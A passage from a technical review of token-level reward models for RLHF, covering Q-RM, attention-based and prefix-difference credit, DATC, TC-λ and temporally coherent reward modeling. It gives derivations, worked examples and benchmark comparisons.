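where $\bar Z^w$ and $\bar Z^l$ are the average logits of the realised tokens. For one realised token, the gradients are

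$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_t}=-\frac{\beta\,(1-p)}{T_w}\ \text{ in the preferred response},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_t}=\frac{\beta\,(1-p)}{T_l}\ \text{ in the rejected response}$$

In the running example, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 for "It is 5" and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 for "It is 6", the constant lowers $p$ to 0.12. The gradient is −0.059 for "5" and 0.059 for "6", and it cancels for "It" and "is". For $p$ to reach 0.5, the averages would have to differ by 10. Only one token in three differs, so the logits of "5" and "6" would have to differ by 30.

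### What the shortcut does to the Q-value claim

Suppose the logits after "It is" are 1.10 for "5" and 0 for "6", which gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The normalising term is 1.39, which is the highest logit, 1.10, plus 0.29. The assumption about entropy justifies dropping the 0.29.

As evidence for the assumption, Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of Llama-2-70B-Chat along responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found an average of 0.078. At that entropy, dropping the remainder changes the input to the logistic function by at most 0.016, which is negligible. But they measured an ordinary language model, while the assumption is about the trained scoring model, and the loss doesn't keep that model's entropy low. Near-zero entropy also means that almost every prefix has only one acceptable next token, which is more plausible in arithmetic than in conversation.

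The bigger problem is using the constant 1.10 in place of the difference in highest logits. When entropy is low, the highest logit nearly equals the normalising term, and subtracting that term is what makes a log probability relative to the other tokens that could have come next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference varies between pairs and plot its distribution, but they keep the constant because it simplifies training and works well in practice.

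A constant approximates $\gamma$ poorly, because the true $\gamma$ changes sign when the two responses swap places. With $\gamma$ fixed at 2, two responses with equal average logits each have a 12% chance of beating the other, though those chances should add up to 100%. Chen and colleagues chose the value by trying 1, 2 and 5. The constant acts as a margin, like the one in Meng and colleagues' SimPO, which uses the same loss with log probabilities in place of logits. Meng and colleagues found that a larger margin improves the policy's text up to a point and then harms it.

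Without the normalising term, the loss is close to that of Yang and colleagues, who also averaged token scores. Q-RM's scores are unbounded, though, and its loss adds a scale factor and a margin. Chen and colleagues' original preference model averaged token rewards, which $\beta Z$ replaces in the loss. So if that preference model is right, the loss supports calling $Z$ a reward at least as much as calling it a Q-value.

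The two readings give different answers when a mistake comes early. Take "It is 5, of course" and "It is 6, of course", with six tokens each counting the comma, and a reward of 1 at the end for the right answer. If the best policy always writes the right answer, these are the quantities for the wrong response:

| Quantity | It | is | 6 | , | of | course | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
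| Q-value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Q-value minus value | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |

The right response has averages of 1 and 0. The average rewards of the two responses differ by 0.17, as do the averages in the second row. The averages of the Q-values differ by 0.67, because they count the same mistake again at every later token. Subtracting the value prevents this repeated counting, and the normalising term supplies that value.

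Chen and colleagues also prove that, for the best policy, a token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, multiplied by $\beta$, equals its Q-value minus the average Q-value. This holds for any softmax policy whose log probabilities, multiplied by $\beta$, equal the Q-value minus the value. The trained model's log probabilities don't have to meet this condition, because the loss contains only the logits of tokens that appear in the training responses.

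Other research that treats logits as Q-values keeps the normalising term. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that an ordinary language model's logits are optimal Q-values for a certain objective if its training texts are nearly optimal. Ordinary next-token training uses the full softmax, which includes the normalising term. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this term as the value of a prefix, and measures a token's contribution by subtracting the next prefix's value from the token's Q-value.

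Q-RM's scores may still carry information about future reward. As with Yang and colleagues' scores, averaging over many pairs gives a high score to a token that tends to lead to correct answers, even if the token comes long before the answer. Such a score would be closer to a Q-value for the models that wrote the training responses than to one for the policy that later uses the scores.

### Using the scores in PPO and REINFORCE

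Preference labels determine only differences between scores, so the logits have no natural zero. Chen and colleagues standardise the logits over all tokens in the batch before each update. If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, a logit of 5 for the token "5" becomes 0.5, and a logit of 1 for the token "6" becomes −1.5.

REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability by that token's standardised score. This makes the policy more likely to write "5" and less likely to write "6". The update doesn't add rewards from later tokens, because the score is supposed to include them already.

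For PPO, Q-RM calculates each token's advantage by subtracting a KL penalty and the output of a value network from the standardised score. For the same reason, it skips generalised advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses to carry later rewards back to earlier tokens.

The value network also approximates the derivation, in which the value of a prefix is the average of $Z$ over all candidate tokens, weighted by $\phi^*$. Computing that average would again mean scoring the vocabulary, so the network learns to predict the standardised score of whichever token the policy wrote. Its best prediction is the average of these scores weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the policy writes "5" three-quarters of the time, the value after "It is" is 0 and the advantages are 0.5 and −1.5.

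Chen and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation that may make the value network inaccurate. It probably does little harm, because subtracting any number that depends only on the prefix changes the noise in the policy's updates but not their average. For example, if $\phi^*$ gave "5" a probability of almost 1, the value would be 0.5 and the advantages would be 0 and −2, but the average update would be the same.

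The same fact weakens the objection to the missing normalising term, which also depends only on the prefix. For reinforcement learning, the logits must rank the candidates correctly after each prefix, but an arbitrary offset shared by all of them doesn't matter. It is still unclear whether training with a loss that never directly compares those candidates produces the correct ranking.

Another limitation they list is that they treat relative scores as absolute. Standardising sets the batch average to zero, so some tokens get negative scores even if every response in the batch is excellent. REINFORCE has no value network to correct for how easy or hard each prefix is, which adds noise. The results below suggest that this noise did not do much damage.

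### Six reward models on the same data

For the mathematics tests, Chen and colleagues sampled 108 responses to each problem from nine language models. They paired responses that reached the right answer with responses that didn't, which gave 45,364 pairs for GSM8K and 94,941 for MATH. The preference labels therefore come from checking answers. All six reward models started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and trained on the same pairs. The policy was a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

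The table gives Pass@1, the percentage of problems that the policy solves with a single answer. The averages are over GSM8K and MATH.

| Reward model | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | Average, PPO | Average, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 63.08 | 27.57 | 45.33 | 45.33 |
| Response-level model | 66.26 | 27.22 | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| Response-level score split by attention weights | 65.75 | 27.69 | 46.72 | 45.81 |
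| Log ratios trained on right and wrong answers | 66.12 | 27.87 | 47.00 | 46.70 |
| DPO log ratios | 68.67 | 27.39 | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Yang and colleagues' averaged scores | 66.11 | 30.94 | 48.53 | 47.08 |
| Q-RM | 72.23 | 32.95 | 52.59 | 53.28 |

Q-RM leads by several points in every column except MATH under PPO, where Yang and colleagues' method comes within about two points. Their method is the most similar to Q-RM, but it trails overall by 4 points under PPO and 6 under REINFORCE. The gap may come from Q-RM's unbounded logits, its margin or, under PPO, the fact that it skips advantage estimation, but no published ablation separates the effects of these differences.

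The PPO settings may also have put the response-level model at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.9 per token for PPO. With that discount, a reward given at the end of a response has only 0.5% of its value fifty tokens earlier, so it would have little effect on most of a long solution. The discount doesn't reduce Q-RM's scores, because each one applies directly to its own token.

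RLOO, an algorithm that compares several whole answers to the same prompt, did better with response-level rewards, averaging 50.25. Q-RM beat it by 2.3 points with PPO and 3.0 with REINFORCE. RLOO had the advantage of learning from four answers per problem instead of one.

Q-RM also kept the policy's answers varied. On MATH, PPO with Q-RM raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right from 55.48% to 64.19%, whereas RLOO lowered it to 47.44%. Yang and colleagues' scores raised it to 62.65%.

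#### Beyond mathematics

Q-RM's advantage was smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where the reward models were trained on UltraFeedback. Q-RM had the best results under REINFORCE, but Yang and colleagues' method had the best results under PPO.

| Reward model | PPO, win rate (%) | PPO, length-corrected | REINFORCE, win rate (%) | REINFORCE, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level model | 24.46 | 24.33 | 26.39 | 26.53 |
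| DPO log ratios | 25.64 | 25.76 | 24.28 | 24.51 |
| Yang and colleagues' averaged scores | 28.93 | 26.46 | 26.38 | 25.44 |
| Q-RM | 27.24 | 26.05 | 29.34 | 27.07 |

The standard error of the uncorrected win rates is around 1.4 points, so the order of the top two methods under PPO could be due to chance. The weaker results are consistent with the suspicion that the low-entropy assumption holds better for arithmetic than for conversation, though the training labels also differed.

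On QA-Feedback, which tests answering questions from a text, separate reward models graded the answers. Under PPO, replacing the response-level reward model with Q-RM raised relevance from 0.469 to 0.551 and completeness from 0.533 to 0.555. Factuality barely changed, from 0.680 to 0.681, although one would expect token scores to help most with factual errors, which often involve only a few words.

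#### Model size

A 70-billion-parameter reward model is far better at mathematics than a 3-billion-parameter policy, and token scores may pass on more of that ability than a single score can. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested reward models and policies of equal size under REINFORCE, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as both on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both on MATH. Q-RM still beat the response-level model and the DPO log ratios. They didn't include Yang and colleagues' method in this test. They still recommend a large reward model, and they list Q-RM's dependence on a strong starting model as a limitation.

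### Twelve times faster and eleven times faster

Chen and colleagues report that on GSM8K, PPO with Q-RM matched the accuracy of PPO with the response-level model after about a twelfth as many training samples. On MATH, they found Q-RM about 11 times as efficient as a model trained on PRM800K, a large collection of human labels for individual reasoning steps.

Both ratios depend on how little the competing reward model improved the policy. In the main comparison, the response-level model under PPO improved accuracy on GSM8K by only 3 points, so Q-RM had only a small gain to match. The step-level model raised accuracy on MATH from 27.57% to at most 28.20%. Q-RM reached 31.60% in that experiment, which is better evidence for the method than the speed ratio.

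The ratios also count only the samples used to train the policy, not the compute needed to generate 108 responses per problem and train the reward model. For the step-level model, the main expense would be the human labels, which Q-RM doesn't need.

Chen and colleagues used Q-RM to score the policy's responses before and after PPO. After training, the responses had fewer low-scoring tokens but hardly any more high-scoring ones. Judged by Q-RM's own scores, the policy seems to have improved mainly by avoiding bad tokens.

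### More accurate reward models, worse policies

Q-RM was the least accurate of the three reward models that Chen and colleagues compared on labelled pairs. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the response-level model ranked 87.2% of pairs correctly, DPO's log ratios 84.7% and Q-RM 82.2%. On the safety part, the figures were 78.8%, 77.8% and 71.4%. The order was similar on pairs from GSM8K, yet the policy trained with Q-RM performed best on GSM8K.

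Chen and colleagues explain that a response-level model learns to get the overall score right without accounting for individual tokens, which matter more in reinforcement learning. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the average of Q-RM's token scores, so it isn't direct evidence that the individual scores are better.

Earlier studies of response-level reward models also found that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that policies trained with moderately accurate reward models outperformed those trained with the most accurate ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concludes that accuracy alone predicts policy quality poorly, and can predict it even less well when the test prompts differ from those the policy will face.

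Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation based on reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the responses that the policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives the likely ones scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. They prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

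$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times as long.

They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. One of their six reward models ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were deliberately squeezed together, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the model with squeezed scores. With longer training, an inaccurate reward model can start to make the policy worse.

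Accuracy also depends on where the test responses come from. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model without any of the policy's own responses. It ranked 76.2% of pairs from a public dataset correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs that the policy had written. Chen and colleagues' GSM8K pairs came from nine other models, so their accuracy figures may be a poor measure of how well each reward model ranked responses from the policy being trained.

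Reward variance could explain part of Q-RM's success. In the earlier comparison of linear heads and log ratios, the linear heads consistently separated the two responses in a pair more widely, relative to the spread of their scores. Q-RM's unnormalised logits might do the same. Chen and colleagues cite the work on variance but don't report the variance of their own reward models. Standardising over a batch of different prompts also doesn't equalise the spread among responses to the same prompt.

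A mismatch between the starting models of the reward model and the policy could be another factor. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that PPO results were about equally good for reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but that high-scoring reward models often failed to help when they came from a different starting model than the policy. The starting models differed in Chen and colleagues' main comparison, but Q-RM also came out ahead in the equal-size test, where they were the same, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

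The length of training can also reverse a ranking. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models as reward models and had them write out their verdicts. A policy trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803 (a score based on head-to-head comparisons). By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the same judge before it was fine-tuned.

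Accuracy matters more when a reward model chooses among finished answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this, and *RewardBench 2* found that benchmark scores predicted the results well. Q-RM's low accuracy makes it a doubtful candidate for this use. Chen and colleagues tested it only as a source of training rewards and left choosing among answers and guided decoding to future work.

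## Training every partial response to predict the final score

Q-RM requires a reward model trained with its own loss. Several groups have instead tried to get token scores from the response-level model that most developers already have, since its reward head can produce an output after every token. But the outputs before the last token carry little information, which is why Nikulkov found midpoint accuracies of only 48 to 60%. They also fluctuate from token to token, by a typical 3.0 in a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large as their typical distance from the final score, 3.7.

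Rashid and colleagues give the example of a reward model that outputs the correct score after the last token and zero after every earlier one. This model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss as well as any other, but it would have no effect on guided decoding until the last token.

### Splitting the final score after training

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use only the final score and divide it by attention. At each position, a transformer combines information from earlier positions, and its attention weights set how much each one contributes. The method takes the weights that the last position gives to the response's tokens, averages them over the parts of the final attention layer and rescales them to add up to 1. With $\alpha_t$ for the weight on token $t$, the token's reward is

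$$\hat r_t=\alpha_t\,r(x,y)$$

If "It is 6" scores −1 and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the tokens get −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy for these rewards is also the best for the original reward. This holds because the shares for each complete response add up to its original score. The same is true of any split, even a random one, so the proof is no evidence that attention identifies the right tokens.

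PPO also assigns credit wrongly when it uses the shares as rewards. It credits each token with the rewards from that token onward, so in the example "It" gets −1 and "6" gets only −0.5, although "6" caused the whole penalty. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless because later tokens can't change them, but here every share depends on the final score, so later tokens can change earlier rewards.

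The table gives average rewards during training on three tasks.

| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention clearly helped on film reviews, but in dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain without any information about which tokens mattered. A language model preferred the attention-trained dialogue policy's answers to the ordinary policy's 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for the policy trained with evenly spread reward.

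This method never uses the untrained outputs, so the midpoint result isn't evidence against it. Its weakness is that it assumes attention measures credit. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy and replaces them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each segment of text by how much it adds to the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge another drawback, shared by *S2T-RLHF*, which is that every token's reward has the same sign.

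#### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, do use the untrained outputs. A token's reward is the change in the reward model's output when that token is added:

$$\hat r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{<t}),\qquad \sum_t\hat r_t=r(x,y)-r(x,\varnothing)$$

The intermediate outputs cancel in the sum and leave only the output for the prompt, which is the same for every response.

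Suppose an ordinary reward model outputs 0.1 after the prompt and then −1.3, 2.0 and 0.9 after "It", "is" and "6". The token rewards are −1.4, 3.3 and −1.1. Their total is right, but the individual rewards are mostly noise if the intermediate outputs are.

Even so, Li and colleagues report that RED earned higher rewards than ordinary PPO on almost every test. On Nectar, a set of ranked answers to questions, RED raised the average reward of a LLaMA-7B policy from 1.46 to 3.48, whereas attention-based credit lowered it to −0.43. GPT-4 also compared the policies' answers with those of the starting model. RED raised wins from 33.5% to 59.5% for LLaMA-7B. For Llama 3, it raised wins from 38% to 44.5% but also losses from 25.5% to 31.5%, so the margin hardly changed.

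Noisy rewards can do so little harm because of how PPO adds them up. Without discounting, the rewards from token $t$ onward add up to

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{<t})$$

This is the final score minus a number that depends only on the prefix, so the policy's average update stays the same, and PPO's value network can learn to cancel the noise. Li and colleagues' robustness test fits this explanation. They added random noise as large as the rewards' spread to every token's reward, then adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. The policy still did better than with a single reward at the end. RED may therefore help optimisation, but its results are weak evidence that the differences identify the right tokens.

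#### Gradients of the final score

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2026) estimates how the final score would change if the policy changed one token. Its method, DATC, modifies GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, and gives the result to every token in that response as its advantage $A$. DATC weights the tokens differently but keeps their average advantage at $A$.

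One backward pass through the frozen reward model gives the gradient of the final score with respect to each token's input embedding. Multiplying this gradient by the embedding of another candidate $b$ gives a linear estimate of the effect of putting $b$ there instead, with the rest of the response unchanged. Subtracting the policy's average over all candidates leaves an estimated advantage $C_t(b)$. The token's credit $d_t$ and weight $w_t$ are then

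$$d_t=\frac1\sigma\Big[\pi(y_t)\,C_t(y_t)-\sum_b\pi(b)^2\,C_t(b)\Big],\qquad w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{A d_s/\tau}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ is a temperature. The credit estimates how fast the final score would rise if GRPO made the realised token more likely. The squared probabilities appear because raising one token's logit also lowers the probabilities of its competitors.

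Suppose that after "It is" the policy gives "5" a probability of 0.75 and "6" a probability of 0.25, that their estimated effects are 1 and 0, and that $\sigma=1$. The estimated advantages are then 0.25 for "5" and −0.75 for "6", and the credits are 0.09 and −0.28. Now suppose that the response "It is 6" has an advantage of −1 and that "It" and "is" have zero credit. DATC standardises the credits within the response. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.29 for "It", 0.29 for "is" and 2.42 for "6", so most of the penalty goes to the wrong number.

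DATC raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a policy based on Qwen3-14B-Base from 37.4% to 49.6%. Randomly shuffling the weights among the tokens lowered it to 32.6%, which is good evidence that the positions of the weights mattered. On the version of Qwen3-14B that already followed instructions, the gain was only 0.9 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. DATC took 6 to 9% more GPU time to train than GRPO.

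Seven people also chose the best of four answers to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 17% and RED 3%. RED's AlpacaEval win rate in this set-up was 13.2%, far below GRPO's. RED may have done so much worse here than with PPO because GRPO has no value network that could learn to cancel the noise in the prefix scores.

DATC avoids the midpoint problem because it differentiates the only output that training has made meaningful. Its estimate is still rough. If a later sentence repeats the "6", changing only the first "6" would make the answer inconsistent, and the effect of swapping whole words may be far from linear. The weights are always positive, so a false statement in a good response still becomes more likely. DATC also requires the policy and the reward model to share a vocabulary.

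### Targets for partial responses

The other approach is to train the earlier outputs too. Rashid and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry loss at every length, comparing the first token of each response, then the first two, and so on. Each pair of prefixes gets the same label as the complete responses. For "It is 5" and "It is 6", the first two comparisons have no effect because the prefixes are identical, and the third raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

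*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) proves that, with unlimited data, the logistic function of the difference between two prefix scores is the probability that a response beginning with the first prefix is preferred to one beginning with the second. The method depends on labels that prefixes inherit from complete responses, although annotators never judged the prefixes themselves. It therefore filters these labels with a reward model trained on complete responses.

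With pass or fail labels, trainers usually copy the label onto every token. Early in a response this is a noisy target, because the result still depends on text to come. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, replace part of the label with the model's own later predictions. If a model's predictions are right, the prediction after one token must equal the average prediction after the next:

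$$p(\text{right}\mid y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{right}\mid y_{\le t+1})\big]$$

Their method, TC-λ, trains the output at position $t$ toward the target

$$z_t=\lambda^{T-t}c+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}p_{t+k}$$

where $c$ is the label and $p_{t+k}$ is the prediction $k$ tokens later. Setting $\lambda=1$ copies the label onto every token, and $\lambda=0$ uses only the next prediction, except at the last token, whose target is always the label. Suppose "It is 5" has the label 1 and the predictions after its three tokens are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With $\lambda=0.5$, the targets are 0.78, 0.95 and 1.

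To show why this could save data, Maystre and colleagues analyse a process that moves through layers of $W$ states, where each state is equally likely to lead to any state in the next layer. For states in the first layer, learning from the next prediction reduces the squared error by a factor of $W$ compared with learning from final labels, because paths from different starting states pass through the same later states and their results can be pooled. Different text prefixes never lead to the same later prefix, because each prefix contains its whole history. If every prefix had a separate score, both methods would therefore give the same answer. Any saving in a language model must come from the network representing different prefixes similarly, and Maystre and colleagues accept that the theory no longer strictly applies there.

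The method helped in practice. On one set of medical abstracts, a model trained on copied labels needed about ten times as many parameters to match one trained with TC-λ. On school mathematics problems, a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters distinguished right from wrong solutions almost 70% of the time after eight tokens. Maystre and colleagues started twice as many solutions as they needed and used early scores to drop the less promising half after ten tokens. This reached the same accuracy with 23 to 33% fewer tokens. *TDRM* (2025) trains step scores on similar targets, for use in both reinforcement learning and choosing among finished answers.

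### Temporally coherent reward modeling

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), brings this idea to preference pairs. It keeps the scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores and adds two losses for each response. With $r_k$ for the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score, they are

$$L_{\text{look}}=\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

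The lookahead loss pulls each output toward the final score, and the smoothness loss pulls it toward the next output. In the main experiments their weights were 0.01 and 0.1. The stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, makes training treat the number in brackets as a fixed target. The gradients with respect to $r_k$ are therefore $2(r_k-r_K)$ and $2(r_k-r_{k+1})$, and neither loss pushes directly on the final score. Without the stop-gradient, training could also lower the losses by pulling the final scores toward the earlier outputs, which would work against the Bradley-Terry loss.

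In the running example, the final scores are 0.7 for "It is 5" and 0.9 for "It is 6". If the output after "It is" starts at 0.2, the lookahead gradients are −1.0 from the first response and −1.4 from the second, so both raise the output. The gradients cancel when the output reaches 0.8, the mean of the two final scores.

The best prediction for any prefix is the mean of its continuations' final scores. The average squared distance from those scores to a prediction $m$ is their variance plus the squared distance from $m$ to their mean. Only the second term depends on $m$, and it is zero when $m$ is the mean. For the smoothness loss, the same argument applies one token at a time, working backward from the end. The best output one token before the end is the average final score, the best output before that is an average of those averages, and so on to the start.

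The stop-gradient also matters for this second result. Without it, training could move both sides of each difference, so the best output would lie halfway between the previous output and the expected next one, and each output would lag behind the evidence.

The lookahead and smoothness losses correspond to the two standard ways to train a value network. The lookahead loss works like Monte Carlo learning, which compares the value of a prefix with the reward that eventually arrives. The smoothness loss works like temporal-difference learning, which compares that value with the value one step later. The one difference is that TCRM uses its own final score, while a value network in reinforcement learning gets its final reward from outside. If TCRM's final score is wrong, training pushes the earlier outputs toward the same wrong score.

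### Accuracy at the midpoint

Nikulkov trained each kind of reward model on the same public preference data, with seven base models. For TC-λ, Nikulkov added its targets to the Bradley-Terry loss. Implicit PRM is Yuan and colleagues' log-ratio model, here trained on preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly when given only the first half of each response.

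| Base model | Ordinary | Implicit PRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | – | 88.9 |

On complete responses, TCRM stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary model at every size, while Implicit PRM was 6 to 11 points worse. Halfway through a response, Implicit PRM was clearly better on the two smallest models and TCRM on the two largest. This difference may not be due to size alone, because Nikulkov used smaller batches for the two largest models and TCRM did 10 points better on Llama than on a Qwen model of the same size.

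TCRM's lead over TC-λ probably comes from the direct link to the final score. Nikulkov set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so the final score of a response has a weight of only 0.00004 in the target for a token 200 places before the end. Information from the end has to travel back through many intermediate predictions. Tests of the added losses on Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation:

| Added loss and its weight | Complete responses (%) | First halves (%) |
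|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 53.4 |
| Smoothness, 0.1 | 92.4 | 61.1 |
| Smoothness, 3 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Smoothness, 10 | 87.3 | 76.7 |
| Lookahead, 0.01 | 92.7 | 77.9 |
| Lookahead, 0.1 | 88.3 | 66.8 |
| Lookahead, 1 | 72.8 | 68.4 |
| Smoothness, 0.1, and lookahead, 0.01 | 92.5 | 84.7 |

Too large a weight on either loss makes the final scores less accurate. The stop-gradient can't prevent this, because all the outputs share one network. If the weight is large enough, the midpoint predictions also get worse, because they are trained to match a less accurate final score.

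Nikulkov also writes that final accuracy falls faster without the stop-gradient, but the published figures for the lookahead loss mostly show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. At the weight of 0.01 that Nikulkov chose, the two versions had practically the same accuracy. The argument for the stop-gradient is sound in theory, but these experiments don't show a benefit.

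Midpoint accuracy also depends partly on the dataset. A Llama-based TCRM trained and tested on Skywork data ranked 84.6% of first halves correctly, but similar models trained and tested on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF reached only 76.1% and 66.1%. Ordinary models were near chance on all three datasets.

### From running scores to token credit

The difference between neighbouring outputs, $r_k-r_{k-1}$, is the token's credit. RED uses the same formula, but TCRM has trained the outputs it subtracts. Suppose further training moves the final scores in the running example to 1.8 and −0.2. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their mean is still 0.8:

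| Token | Output before | Output after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Nikulkov sets the score of an empty response to zero, so the first token, "It", would get a credit of 0.8. That number means little because preference labels don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

In Nikulkov's Fibonacci example, the wrong number gets a large negative credit, and the correct numbers after it get positive credits. Another response lists ten correct numbers and then an eleventh, and its score falls when the list goes past the requested length.

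The credits measure changes in the expected result, which isn't always the same as whether a token is right. When scoring answers to a question about the capital of Italy, a reward model based on Qwen3-32B gave its highest score to the bare answer "Rome". When the response continued with "also known as The Eternal City", the score fell, then partly recovered once the addition proved to be true. Nothing in the text was false when the score fell, but a longer answer had more chances to go wrong. The token that marks the end of a response often gets a large credit for a similar reason, because it confirms that nothing else will follow.

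ProcessBench is a larger test of such credits, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't. The models below have 8 billion parameters unless the table gives another size.

| Reward model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-based credit | Final answers | 24.7 |
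| Implicit PRM (trained on pairs) | Final answers | 43.2 |
| TCRM | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Steps | 78.3 |

TCRM's lead over Implicit PRM is small and uneven. TCRM scored lower on school problems (68.9 against 72.1) and higher on olympiad problems (34.8 against 28.0). A TCRM trained on general preference data instead of mathematics scored only 23.7.

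The gap to the best models trained on step labels is much larger. Model size doesn't explain it, because the 7-billion-parameter version is almost as good as the 72-billion one. Several older models trained on step labels scored between 26 and 42, so step labels don't guarantee a good result. Predicting the final score evidently provides some information about where an error is, but far less than good step labels do.

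### One model for reward and value

PPO normally needs a reward model and a value network, and trainers often start the value network as a copy of the reward model. With ordinary reward models, Nikulkov found that the value network took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, and the policy learned from poor estimates in the meantime. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps didn't help, because it wasted the data from those steps.

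A TCRM already predicts the final score from every prefix, so one frozen copy can do both jobs. Nikulkov compared this with ordinary PPO, using models with 8 billion parameters, and also tried adding a small trainable LoRA adapter for the values:

| Set-up | Peak memory per GPU (GB) | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75.1 | 66.4 |
| Frozen TCRM for both | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| TCRM with an adapter for values | 54.9 | 67.7 |

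The frozen version used 27% less memory and 19% less time per step, and its policy scored similarly to ordinary PPO's under a separate reward model. The adapter version also reduced memory use, but not the time per step.

The stronger test of quality was on the adapter version. A language model compared TCRM's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of ordinary PPO, and preferred TCRM's 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's 34.3%. In the remaining cases, it judged the answers tied or its preference changed with their order. The test showed no measurable loss in quality, but with 1,000 prompts it would be hard to rule out a true difference of five points in either direction. There is no such comparison for the frozen version, which has the largest savings.

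Two settings made the frozen version easier to get right. Nikulkov put the KL penalty in the policy's loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the value of a prefix was simply the expected final score. The runs also used full, undiscounted returns, which makes a token's advantage

$$A_t=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{<t})$$

This equals the undiscounted sum of RED's rewards, so here too errors in the prefix score can't bias the policy's average update. That helps explain why a frozen value model kept working as the policy changed. It also means that the experiment didn't test using the differences between neighbouring outputs as token rewards, which Nikulkov leaves to future work.

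### What the outputs average over

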